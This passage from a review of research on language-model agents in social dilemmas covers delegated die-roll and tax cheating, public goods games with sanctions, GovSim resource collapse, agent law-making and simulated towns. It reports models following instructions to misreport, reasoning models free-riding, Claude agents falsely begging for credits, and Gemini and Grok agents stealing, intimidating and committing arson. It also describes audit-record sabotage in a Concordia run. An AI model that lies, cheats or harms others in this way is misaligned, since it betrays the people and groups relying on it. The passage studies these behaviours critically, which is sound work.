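To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", while those who used the dial only had to move it toward profit. Results were similar in a second experiment with 801 people, where those offered a program could choose whether to use it and about half did.

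The exact figure of 15 percent needs some caution because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest 14 percent of the time, and even a small move toward profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the classification does not explain the whole effect.

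Later experiments let people write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the rate for people who wrote rules. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other people to. In another task, participants had a machine or another person declare their income, which was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they asked machines to declare 82.9 percent of it and people to declare 85.0 percent.

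The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. The most effective safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less reliable. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

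### Firm commitments and vague instructions

Committing to a strategy in advance can help cooperation because it prevents some of the reactions that make groups fail. A player who sees another give nothing in the fourth round may stop contributing out of anger, or wait to see who will pay. Someone who must choose an agent before the first round has to think about the final result and cannot react in anger later. Committing in advance also prevents useful corrections, which is why groups that programmed their agents could narrowly miss the target.

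The benefit may not require a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe work by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a program than when they dealt with others directly. The result was the same when people simply stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. This suggests that deciding in advance made people fairer.

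Commitment can also serve selfish ends if others learn of it in time. Suppose five members of a group discover that the sixth has an agent that will give nothing. If they each give 24 units, they keep 16, which is far better than letting the group fail, and the sixth keeps all 40. The Brussels participants chose their agents without knowing what the others had chosen, so nobody could pressure the others this way before the game.

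Vague instructions make cheating easier because they let someone ask for a profitable result without spelling out the dishonest act. The participants who chose or programmed agents for the collective-risk game had to decide what the agent would do, so they could not easily deny responsibility for an agent that never contributed. But explicit instructions are not enough to keep people honest. Participants who wrote rules for reporting die rolls also committed in advance to specific conduct, and they still cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

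The incentives also differed between the two lines of research. In the collective-risk game at 90 percent risk, an agent that contributes can protect its owner's money, whereas honesty in the die-roll task only costs money. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people saw how each agent had reported earlier rolls before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents. Letting people choose between clearly described agents therefore does not lead to good conduct when bad conduct earns them more money.

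Neither line of research shows what would happen if people gave an agent a vague goal in the collective-risk game. Researchers could test this by having some participants set a dial between the group's success and their own earnings, and others specify every contribution. If vagueness lets people avoid responsibility, those with the dial should free-ride more often.

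## Language models choosing between groups with and without sanctions

In the previous section's experiments, players could not reward or punish each other. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people decide every round whether to join a group whose members could. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues closely replicated this experiment with language models in 2025 and found that reasoning models often free-rode. No people took part in the 2025 experiment, so its results cover only how models behave toward copies of themselves.

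### People moved to the group with sanctions

In the human experiment, 12 people played together for 30 rounds, and each began every round by joining either a sanction-free group or a sanctioning group. Both groups played the public goods game with 20 tokens per member and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanction-free group kept and members of the sanctioning group could spend on one another. Each token spent either added one token to the targeted member's payoff or removed three.

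Gürerk and colleagues ran this with seven sets of 12 people. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give the original results next to those of their own replication. The original figures were:

| | Sanctioning group | Sanction-free group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of people, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
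| Average contribution, first round | 12.96 | 7.17 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.29 | 3.21 |
| Average payoff, first round | 39.20 | 44.30 |
| Average payoff, last round | 51.39 | 41.93 |

At the end, 6 of the 84 people were still in the sanction-free society, so the original abstract exaggerates slightly when it describes that society as "fully depopulated".

Joining the sanctioning group cost people money at first because of the punishment. A reward moves one token from one member to another and leaves the total unchanged. A punishment token destroys four, one from the member who spends it and three from the target. The average payoff in a round is therefore:

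40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per member

With the figures in the table, this gives about 2.1 punishment tokens per member in the first round and 0.05 in the last. By then members had almost stopped punishing one another, though they still could, and contributions stayed close to the maximum.

The replication involved 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, five of which met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of people chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than the group without sanctions. People's initial reluctance to join the sanctioning group replicated less well than their later move to it, as more than half of participants in every laboratory chose that group in the first round.

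### Seven copies of one model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the tokens, the multiplier and the prices of rewards and punishments, but reduced the game to 15 rounds and seven players, all copies of the same model. Each agent saw its own choices, stated reasons and results from the last five rounds, along with anonymous figures for the others. The agents could not talk, and their identifying numbers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation. The prompts did not give them a goal.

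Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group. The table shows each agent's payoff for the round, including the 20 tokens for sanctions.

| What happens | The withholder gets | Each of the other six gets |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | – | 52 |
| One withholds, and nobody punishes | 67.43 | 47.43 |
| One withholds, and five others spend one punishment token each | 52.43 | 46.43 (47.43 for the one who doesn't punish) |
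| One withholds, and all six others spend one punishment token each | 49.43 | 46.43 |

An agent gains 15.43 tokens by withholding. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishment, the withholder loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. If only five punish, the withholder still comes out 0.43 tokens ahead. If the punishment leads the withholder to contribute in the next round, each punisher receives 4.57 tokens from that contribution, which more than covers the token they spent.

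Rewards could also encourage agents to contribute. If every contributor gave three tokens to each other contributor, an agent that withheld its contribution would miss out on 18 tokens. But each agent would have to spend 18 tokens every round, and an agent that accepted the rewards without giving any would end up 18 tokens ahead. The threat of punishment requires no spending in rounds when everyone contributes.

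### Which models cooperated

The researchers tested four conventional language models and three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. One reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, ran at three levels of effort. Free-riding in the table means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Runs | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
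|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
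| o1-mini | 5 | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B came closest to the people in the human experiment, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. One of its agents gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. GPT-4o-mini chose the sanction-free group about 41 percent of the time, but it still contributed steadily and never free-rode.

In the o1-mini groups, by contrast, agents abandoned the sanctioning group and contributions fell to zero. Agents averaged 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 they would have had if every agent had always chosen the sanction-free group and contributed nothing.

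The paper follows one o1-mini agent in detail. In the first round, the agent joined the sanctioning group, hoping to encourage higher contributions, and gave 10 tokens. It finished the round with −10.71 tokens, so under the rules the others must have given it at least eight punishment tokens. In the second round it moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing, and it later cited its first-round loss as a reason to stay there. This is only one agent, but it began free-riding after other copies of the same model had punished it harshly for giving half its tokens. People also lost money in the sanctioning group at first, but they still moved toward it.

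### Rewards in place of punishment

People in the human experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence.

For the most cooperative models, the ratio is weak evidence of this, because their groups have hardly any free-riders to punish. One Llama agent wrote that it would potentially punish members who had not contributed fully, if there were any. The human ratio covers the whole game, including the early rounds, when many people contributed little and others punished them.

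GPT-4o punished almost nobody in the game with two groups, but it punished readily in an experiment with a clear offence. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, told a model that one participant had taken 30 points from another, who lost 50. The model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker, and GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials. When a partner had let GPT-4o itself down, it chose the same punishment in only 13 of 100 trials. Its willingness to punish therefore depends heavily on the situation. Li and Shirado did not offer rewards as an alternative.

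The ratio also doesn't show how much the models punished. The payoff formula above gives only an upper limit, because it can't separate tokens lost to punishment from tokens lost in other ways. That limit is about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round for Llama, 2.6 for o3-mini at high effort and almost none for GPT-4o. Llama agents contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o agents but earned slightly less, 46.8 tokens a round compared with 48.1. In the o1-mini groups, all the punishment took place among the 28 percent of agents that chose sanctions, so each of them may have used around three punishment tokens a round, more than the average Llama agent.

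Still, o1-mini and o3-mini at high effort had plenty of low contributors to punish and even so rewarded more than they punished, so the difference from people is probably real for these models. It is less clear whether rewards would work against a determined free-rider, because the Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek groups never contained one. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the seven agents with a program that never contributes.

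### Does reasoning produce free-riders?

The title of the paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues states that reasoning models become free-riders, but two of the five reasoning configurations had only one run each because of cost. In each run, seven copies of a model make 105 decisions over 15 rounds. Because the copies respond to one another, these decisions are a single observation of how a group develops. Another run of o1-preview could have settled into steady cooperation or collapsed sooner.

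The researchers varied the amount of reasoning within a single model only for o3-mini, which they tested at three levels of effort. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. Free-riding went from 7 percent to zero and then to 30 percent, though the last figure comes from a single run. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions. In the run that the paper quotes, every copy gave exactly 10 tokens in each of 15 rounds. This forgoes half the possible gain, but it is a rigid habit rather than free-riding.

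That leaves o1-mini as the main evidence for the headline claim. It free-rode consistently across five runs, but it differs from the conventional models in size and training as well as reasoning, so we cannot tell from the experiment which difference caused the free-riding.

Li and Shirado came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by comparing models from the same family in a one-shot public goods game. Each of the four players had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. Contributions were doubled and split equally among all four, so a player who contributed 100 points got back 50 from their own contribution.

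| Model family | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Cooperation fell in all four model families, which supports the idea that reasoning lowers it. However, the drop was by far the smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model the researchers tested with reasoning both on and off. In the other three families, they compared two separate models and assumed that each pair shared most of its training.

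Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. It cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and 33 percent of the time when it reasoned in 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last step in the example they give was to "ensure self-interest", so some of the fall may come from the content of the steps rather than their number. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7 percent, although a model may take that request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

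Withholding was the best choice in this one-shot game whatever the others did, so a model that cares only about its own points should withhold more if it reasons better. In the sanctioning group, however, a selfish agent that expects six punishment tokens does better by contributing, so better reasoning could raise contributions there. The results on punishment are mixed. The OpenAI and Google models with reasoning punished less than those without. The DeepSeek and Anthropic models with reasoning were less likely than those without to pay to punish a partner who had given them nothing, but more likely to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. They also demanded a larger share when a partner divided 100 points and a refusal would leave both with nothing.

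Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, without sanctions. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95 percent cooperation and o1 at 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the groups ended below 50 percent cooperation. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents they played with, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o's decline resembles the way conditional cooperators give less after they meet a free-rider, though every player here was a model.

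Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for groups made up only of GPT-4o and 740 for groups made up only of o1. These figures seem to count only what a group gained beyond its endowment, since full cooperation would add 4,000 points over ten rounds. The GPT-4o figure is about five times the o1 figure, but with endowments included, the GPT-4o groups ended with about 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups.

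### Did the models recognise a textbook game?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the agents in their prompt that they were playing "a public goods game" and called the two groups the Sanctioning Institution and the Sanction-Free Institution. Economists have written about this game for decades, so a model trained on their work might repeat the textbook result that selfish players contribute nothing, or the 2006 finding that the sanctioning group wins, instead of reasoning from the rules.

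In a transcript in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model describes a similar task as a classic public goods game and notes that a purely selfish player would contribute nothing. Both players in that round still contributed something, so recognising the game doesn't necessarily lead a model to free-ride.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested the effect of the wording by rewriting the prompt as a story about a community project, with an "Independent Group" and an "Accountable Group". Llama contributed as much as before. o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, while its rate of choosing sanctions stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the wording made no great difference, but a fall of 24 percentage points is not small, and it comes from a single run. The new prompt also encouraged cooperation more openly,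 with a statement that agents' success depended on how well the group worked together and a request to consider the community's success. A neutral prompt without the name of the game or this encouragement would be a better test.

The researchers also changed the rules for these two models. As before, they ran each changed version once, compared with five runs of the original game.

| Rules | Llama contributed | o1-mini contributed |
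|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% of endowment | 26.9% of endowment |
| Multiplier of 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
| Multiplier of 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Punishment removes one token instead of three | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| Punishment costs three tokens instead of one | 92.3% | 16.7% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the original results are robust. It also suggests that neither model was responding closely to its incentives. When each punishment token removes only one token, the other agents need 16 punishment tokens to deter a withholder. Llama still contributed as much as before, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to have kept its contributions high. o1-mini contributed least when the multiplier was 2.5, even though withholding then gains an agent only 12.86 tokens instead of 15.43.

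Llama's stated reasons support the same conclusion. One agent wrote that giving all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Giving everything does maximize the project's earnings, but each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gives it, so the contribution itself lowers that agent's payoff. The agent also hoped that a high contribution would attract rewards, which is a sound reason if the others do give them. A model that cooperates because of an arithmetic mistake might stop if it got better at arithmetic, although its stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

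Some of the reasoning did come from the rules. An o1-preview agent worked out that if it were alone in a group and contributed 20 tokens, it would get 32 back, which is correct under the formula in the prompt. The agent is unlikely to have taken this from the 2006 paper, because a person alone in a group in that experiment could not contribute at all.

The same model can also behave very differently in another version of the dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, with the options labelled by neutral letters. In the cooperation games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 14.3 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2 percent after it had defected. DeepSeek-V3, which never free-rode in the game with sanctions, contributed in only 23 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's one-shot game.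 We can't tell whether the difference comes from the wording, the opponents or the sanctions, but a model's high contribution in one experiment isn't a fixed trait.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models choose a standard response based on the type of game and then stick to it. In this working draft, six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 played a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions decline in that game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not hold back in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Adding punishment did not improve cooperation, and the punishment often fell on high contributors.

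Training also made a difference. Versions of Qwen 2.5 trained further to follow instructions contributed more than the base versions, both at the start and in later rounds. This comparison is within one model family, so it is better evidence about training than a comparison of models from different companies, but Qwen 2.5 is an old model.

### What newer models do

All the models in the two-group game date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Affonso's study includes newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of its 38 games offers a choice between groups with and without sanctions, so it tests the broader claim about reasoning but does not replicate the experiment.

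Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of this variation than whether the model was built for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within half a percentage point of each other. If reasoning by itself caused free-riding, these gaps should have been much larger.

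Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. An organisation that replaces a model with its successor could therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less.

The comparisons between smaller and larger models are less reliable. The smaller models played against one another as well as against simple programs, while nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, faced only the programs and completed one trial of each pairing. Some of the gap between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus may come from this difference in opponents. The difference can't explain the result for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated.

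Newer reasoning models also seem to cooperate more with some partners than with others. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. This looks more like reciprocity than the unconditional free-riding of o1-mini. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) concludes that signals of similarity can also lead models to cooperate. The agents in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues were all copies of one model, but they were not told this in their prompts.

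Affonso's ten-round games suggest that sanctions could strongly affect whether some newer models cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Teo's finding about the last round therefore does not hold for every model. Members of the sanctioning group punish at the end of each round, so even contribution decisions in the last round can have consequences. A model like Gemini 3 Pro might keep contributing to the end there. Claude Opus 4.6 would depend less on the threat of punishment, since it still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round of Affonso's games.

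### If people and models shared the group

Suppose six people in the sanctioning group contribute everything, and a seventh member, an agent, withholds its contribution. The people punish the agent, and it leaves for the other group, as the o1-mini agent did. Under the game's rules, the six people then earn 52 tokens each, the same as if the agent had stayed and contributed, because full cooperation pays the same in a group of any size. The agent earns 40 if it is alone in the other group and contributes nothing. Its departure protects the six people because a free-rider who leaves can no longer draw on their pool. But on a shared road or fishing ground, the agent could leave the institution and keep using the resource.

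An agent that contributes but never punishes would also leave more of the punishing to people. If a group has four people who punish, two such agents and one person who withholds, the four must supply all six punishment tokens, an average of 1.5 each instead of the one each they would spend if the agents also punished. When the withholder starts contributing again, each agent gains 4.57 tokens despite spending nothing on punishment. In the 2006 experiment, only about 22 percent of high contributors punished anyone, so a group that replaced some members with agents that never punish could lose the few people who enforced its rules, even if its average contribution stayed the same.

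## Simulated societies whose agents exhaust resources or break their laws

Researchers have built simulated societies to test whether language models can look after a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, or live under laws they make themselves, over weeks or months. None of these societies includes people.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and take them at the same time. They then see what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass on a pasture or clean water in a river.

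### Harvest and regrowth

If the lake holds 100 tons and each agent takes 10, the 50 tons left over double back to 100. The agents can repeat this for as long as they like. One extra ton each is enough to ruin the lake:

| Start of month | Stock if each agent takes 10 | Stock if each agent takes 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

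In the fourth month, the agents in the last column ask for 55 tons, but only 30 are left. Their total catch is 195 tons, compared with 600 for the careful group over the year.

A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. The lake then recovers only to 80 tons, and the group has to limit itself to 30 tons, or six each, to bring the lake back to 100. Over the two months, the agent that overfished catches 26 tons instead of 20, while each of the others catches 16, and the group loses 10 tons in total.

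### How often the models succeeded

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main comparison failed in every run, and four of them always used up the resource in the first month. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

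The failures may have come from miscalculation rather than free-riding. When models chose a catch with no group to negotiate with, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 percent of the time. An agent that doesn't work out how the stock regrows may overfish without gaining at the others' expense. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that this skill was the cause.

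Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by 22 percent among the four models that had succeeded most often. The agents had used most of the discussion to negotiate limits and share information. Only about 1 percent of it fell into a category that included both punishing others and making excuses. These groups seem to have relied on agreeing on a limit, and hardly at all on reprimanding anyone who exceeded it.

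Piatti and colleagues also tested a hint based on universalization, which in moral philosophy means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the amount above which the resource would shrink if everyone took that much. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

This is weaker evidence for moral reasoning than it may seem, because the sentence also gave the agents the answer to the calculation they had been getting wrong. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the hint out of its GovSim tests because the hint supplies the reasoning from outside. *Kant-Q* (2026) builds universalization into the way simple learning programs choose their catches. Five of these programs kept a version of the same lake full for 12 months and caught 120 tons each, the most that a steady harvest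 allows. However, they were not language models, and they all learned in the same way.

Piatti and colleagues also tested how one selfish member would affect a group of GPT-4o agents. Four agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 (53 to 33 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut it after discussions with the others.

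### Agents that write their own laws

Newer models usually keep a simple shared resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses a similar game with a pool of up to 120 units. When all agents had equal power, the pool lasted the full 12 rounds with every model except OpenAI's o4-mini. When one agent had power over the rest, how long the pool lasted depended mainly on how much that agent took (a correlation of −0.93, based on only six models).

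In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make laws for a GovSim lake. An agent could propose a law as a short computer program, which might set catch limits, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested the program on a copy of the society and showed the agents a preview, and the law took effect if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm ran each of eight models, from four companies, five times in every condition.

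When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed 35, the agents avoided starvation in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The difference was significant before Rehm corrected for running six tests (P = 0.035), but not afterwards (P = 0.211).

Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. In the hardest version, the lake's capacity gradually fell until it could supply only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. Groups with laws avoided starvation in 1 run out of 40, and groups without laws never did.

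The agents did propose expulsion as a solution. Across all the conditions with laws, about one proposal in six would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6 percent of these passed. Rehm then put versions of one expulsion law from a run to a vote under controlled conditions. The law won 8 percent of votes when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

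A shared reserve let some groups avoid starvation without expelling anyone, but most groups still failed. With 100 units in a common treasury, enough to cover a shortfall of seven units a round for 14 rounds, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. The agents had to pass a law to share out the reserve.

### Five towns and their laws

Emergence AI is an enterprise AI startup, according to Angelo (2026) in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports what happened in five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. The towns had the same layout, roles, starting resources and rules. Four of them each ran all ten agents on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of those four models.

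The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Any agent could propose a new law at the town hall, and it passed with 70 percent of the vote. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which agents deserved grants. They could also give credits away or steal them.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | New articles in the constitution |
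|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |

These figures come from one run per town. The company ran each configuration "several times" but does not give the exact number. It says the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied. It also says the results are not causal claims about the models.

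Crime does not explain which towns died out. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day (counting all ten Grok agents as alive for four days), but all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they did not take the actions they needed to survive.

The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents sometimes lied to get credits. In *Emergence World*, the company's paper on the same experiment, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) checked agents' statements against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of agents begging for credits by falsely claiming to have none left, more than in any other town. This is a way of free-riding on other agents' generosity, and the crime figures don't include it. The Claude agents also cast 98 percent of their votes in favour of proposals,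 which suggests that they rarely rejected any.

The agents' instructions partly encouraged the crimes that the rules banned. They listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" had to create productive conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The experiment therefore tested how models handle conflicting instructions as well as whether they obey laws.

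It also can't be used to rank the companies' models, because three of the four were small, cheap versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is above Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line.

### Did a peaceful model turn coercive?

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, peaceful in their own town, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, where they lived among other models. It suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours.

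According to the paper, however, one of the mixed town's two Claude agents, Lovely, committed no crimes. The other, Kade, committed three offences in 4,122 actions, all on the tenth day and all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home and repeatedly set fire to the town library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Agents can recharge only at home, and a fire closes a building for four hours, so the arson also threatened Kade's survival.

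This looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm. Nobody committed arson in the Claude town, so its agents had nothing similar to retaliate against. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a Claude agent also steals from neighbours that have not harmed it.

The Grok agents changed far more, and in the other direction. Offences made up 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that less violent neighbours restrained them. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and only one run of each town was reported, so the difference could also come from the agents' roles or from chance in how the first fights went.

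Agents running on the same model could also behave very differently. Flora and Mira, two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper attributes to individual agents there, while the third committed three. (Emergence AI's own report counts 352 crimes in that town, and the paper puts Flora's fires at 28 in one place and 56 in another.) Crime levelled off late in the run. By then seven of the ten agents had died, according to the company's report, though the paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves.

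Emergence AI, which has a commercial interest in how businesses use agents, concludes in its report that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning controls that designers can prove will block certain actions. That may be good advice, but the experiment doesn't test it, because every town had the same software controls and agents in every town could use the tools for committing crimes.

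### Sabotage in a simulated government

Concordia is a software library in which language models play characters and another model, the Game Master, determines the results of their actions. In an informal experiment with it, twelve agents ran a digital economy with goals such as fair access to markets. Some were assigned to audit, settle disputes or detect fraud. Within two steps, the simulation produced signs of tampering with audit records, fraudulent messages meant to steal access keys, and suspicious requests for access from an internal account.

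A second simulation, in which agents played a national government's ministries and regulators, ended in gridlock. The tax authority and a protected whistleblower gave incompatible accounts of the same facts, and decisions stalled. A leaked recording then set off protests that kept investigators away from evidence at a port, while the police moved their escorts to crowd control.

These results are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the account mostly describes agents discovering sabotage and doesn't identify an agent that carried it out. One agent noticed the tampering, and others found that an archive was corrupt before the crisis began. A language model asked to continue a story about auditors and investigators may well supply something for them to investigate. There were also only two simulations and no comparison group.

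*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) uses a better design. Its agents also play government bodies in Concordia, but the Game Master can only respond to what they do and can't introduce corruption itself, so any corrupt act has to start with an agent.

The gridlock is more believable than the sabotage because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Each agency did its own job, but they had no agreed record to work from. The farmers in the first section had a similar problem when they read one water rota in two ways.

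### Exhausted resources, broken laws and unenforced rules

In GovSim, a resource runs out even though the agents can agree on a limit. The original version had no formal laws to break, and agents could enforce a limit only by talking. In Rehm's version, software applied every law automatically, so enforcement could not lapse. Lawmaking still failed under scarcity, because the agents voted down proposals that might have saved most of them.

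Agents broke laws in the Emergence AI towns. In the Gemini town, crime rose until the last day while the agents went on voting and adding to their constitution. The laws may no longer have restrained the agents, or a few agents may have broken them while the rest obeyed. The crime count isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't include how often the other agents punished an offender. The Grok town's institutions ended only because all its members had died.

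None of these experiments directly tests what happens when members stop enforcing their rules. The second Concordia simulation comes closest, because its investigators could not do their work. A proper test would remove enforcement partway through and later restore it. *PAVE* (2026) notes that earlier studies of agent societies, including the experiment in which models chose between groups with and without sanctions, did not examine whether compliance recovers after enforcement is withdrawn.

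### What societies without people can show

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) distinguishes research that uses agents to simulate people from research on the agents themselves. The simulations above are far more useful for the second purpose. If five of a company's agents share one computing budget, GovSim is a fair model of their situation, and a collapse in GovSim is a reason to set limits before the agents start work. Simulations also let researchers repeat the same month under different rules and see everything the agents said to one another, which would be slow and expensive with people.

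These simulations can't show how people would respond to the agents. Suppose a person replaces one of the five fishers and takes 20 tons a month. The four agents can keep the lake at 100 tons only by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each. Only an experiment with people can show whether someone would take 20 tons after seeing the agents cut back. The earlier experiments suggest that some would, since many people exploited machines they expected to cooperate. Others might take less, out of fairness or for fear of ruining the lake.

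People can also do things that these agents can't, such as switching an agent off or taking its owner to court. They may stop fishing together if they come to expect less of one another. Piatti and colleagues describe adding people to GovSim as a promising next step.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

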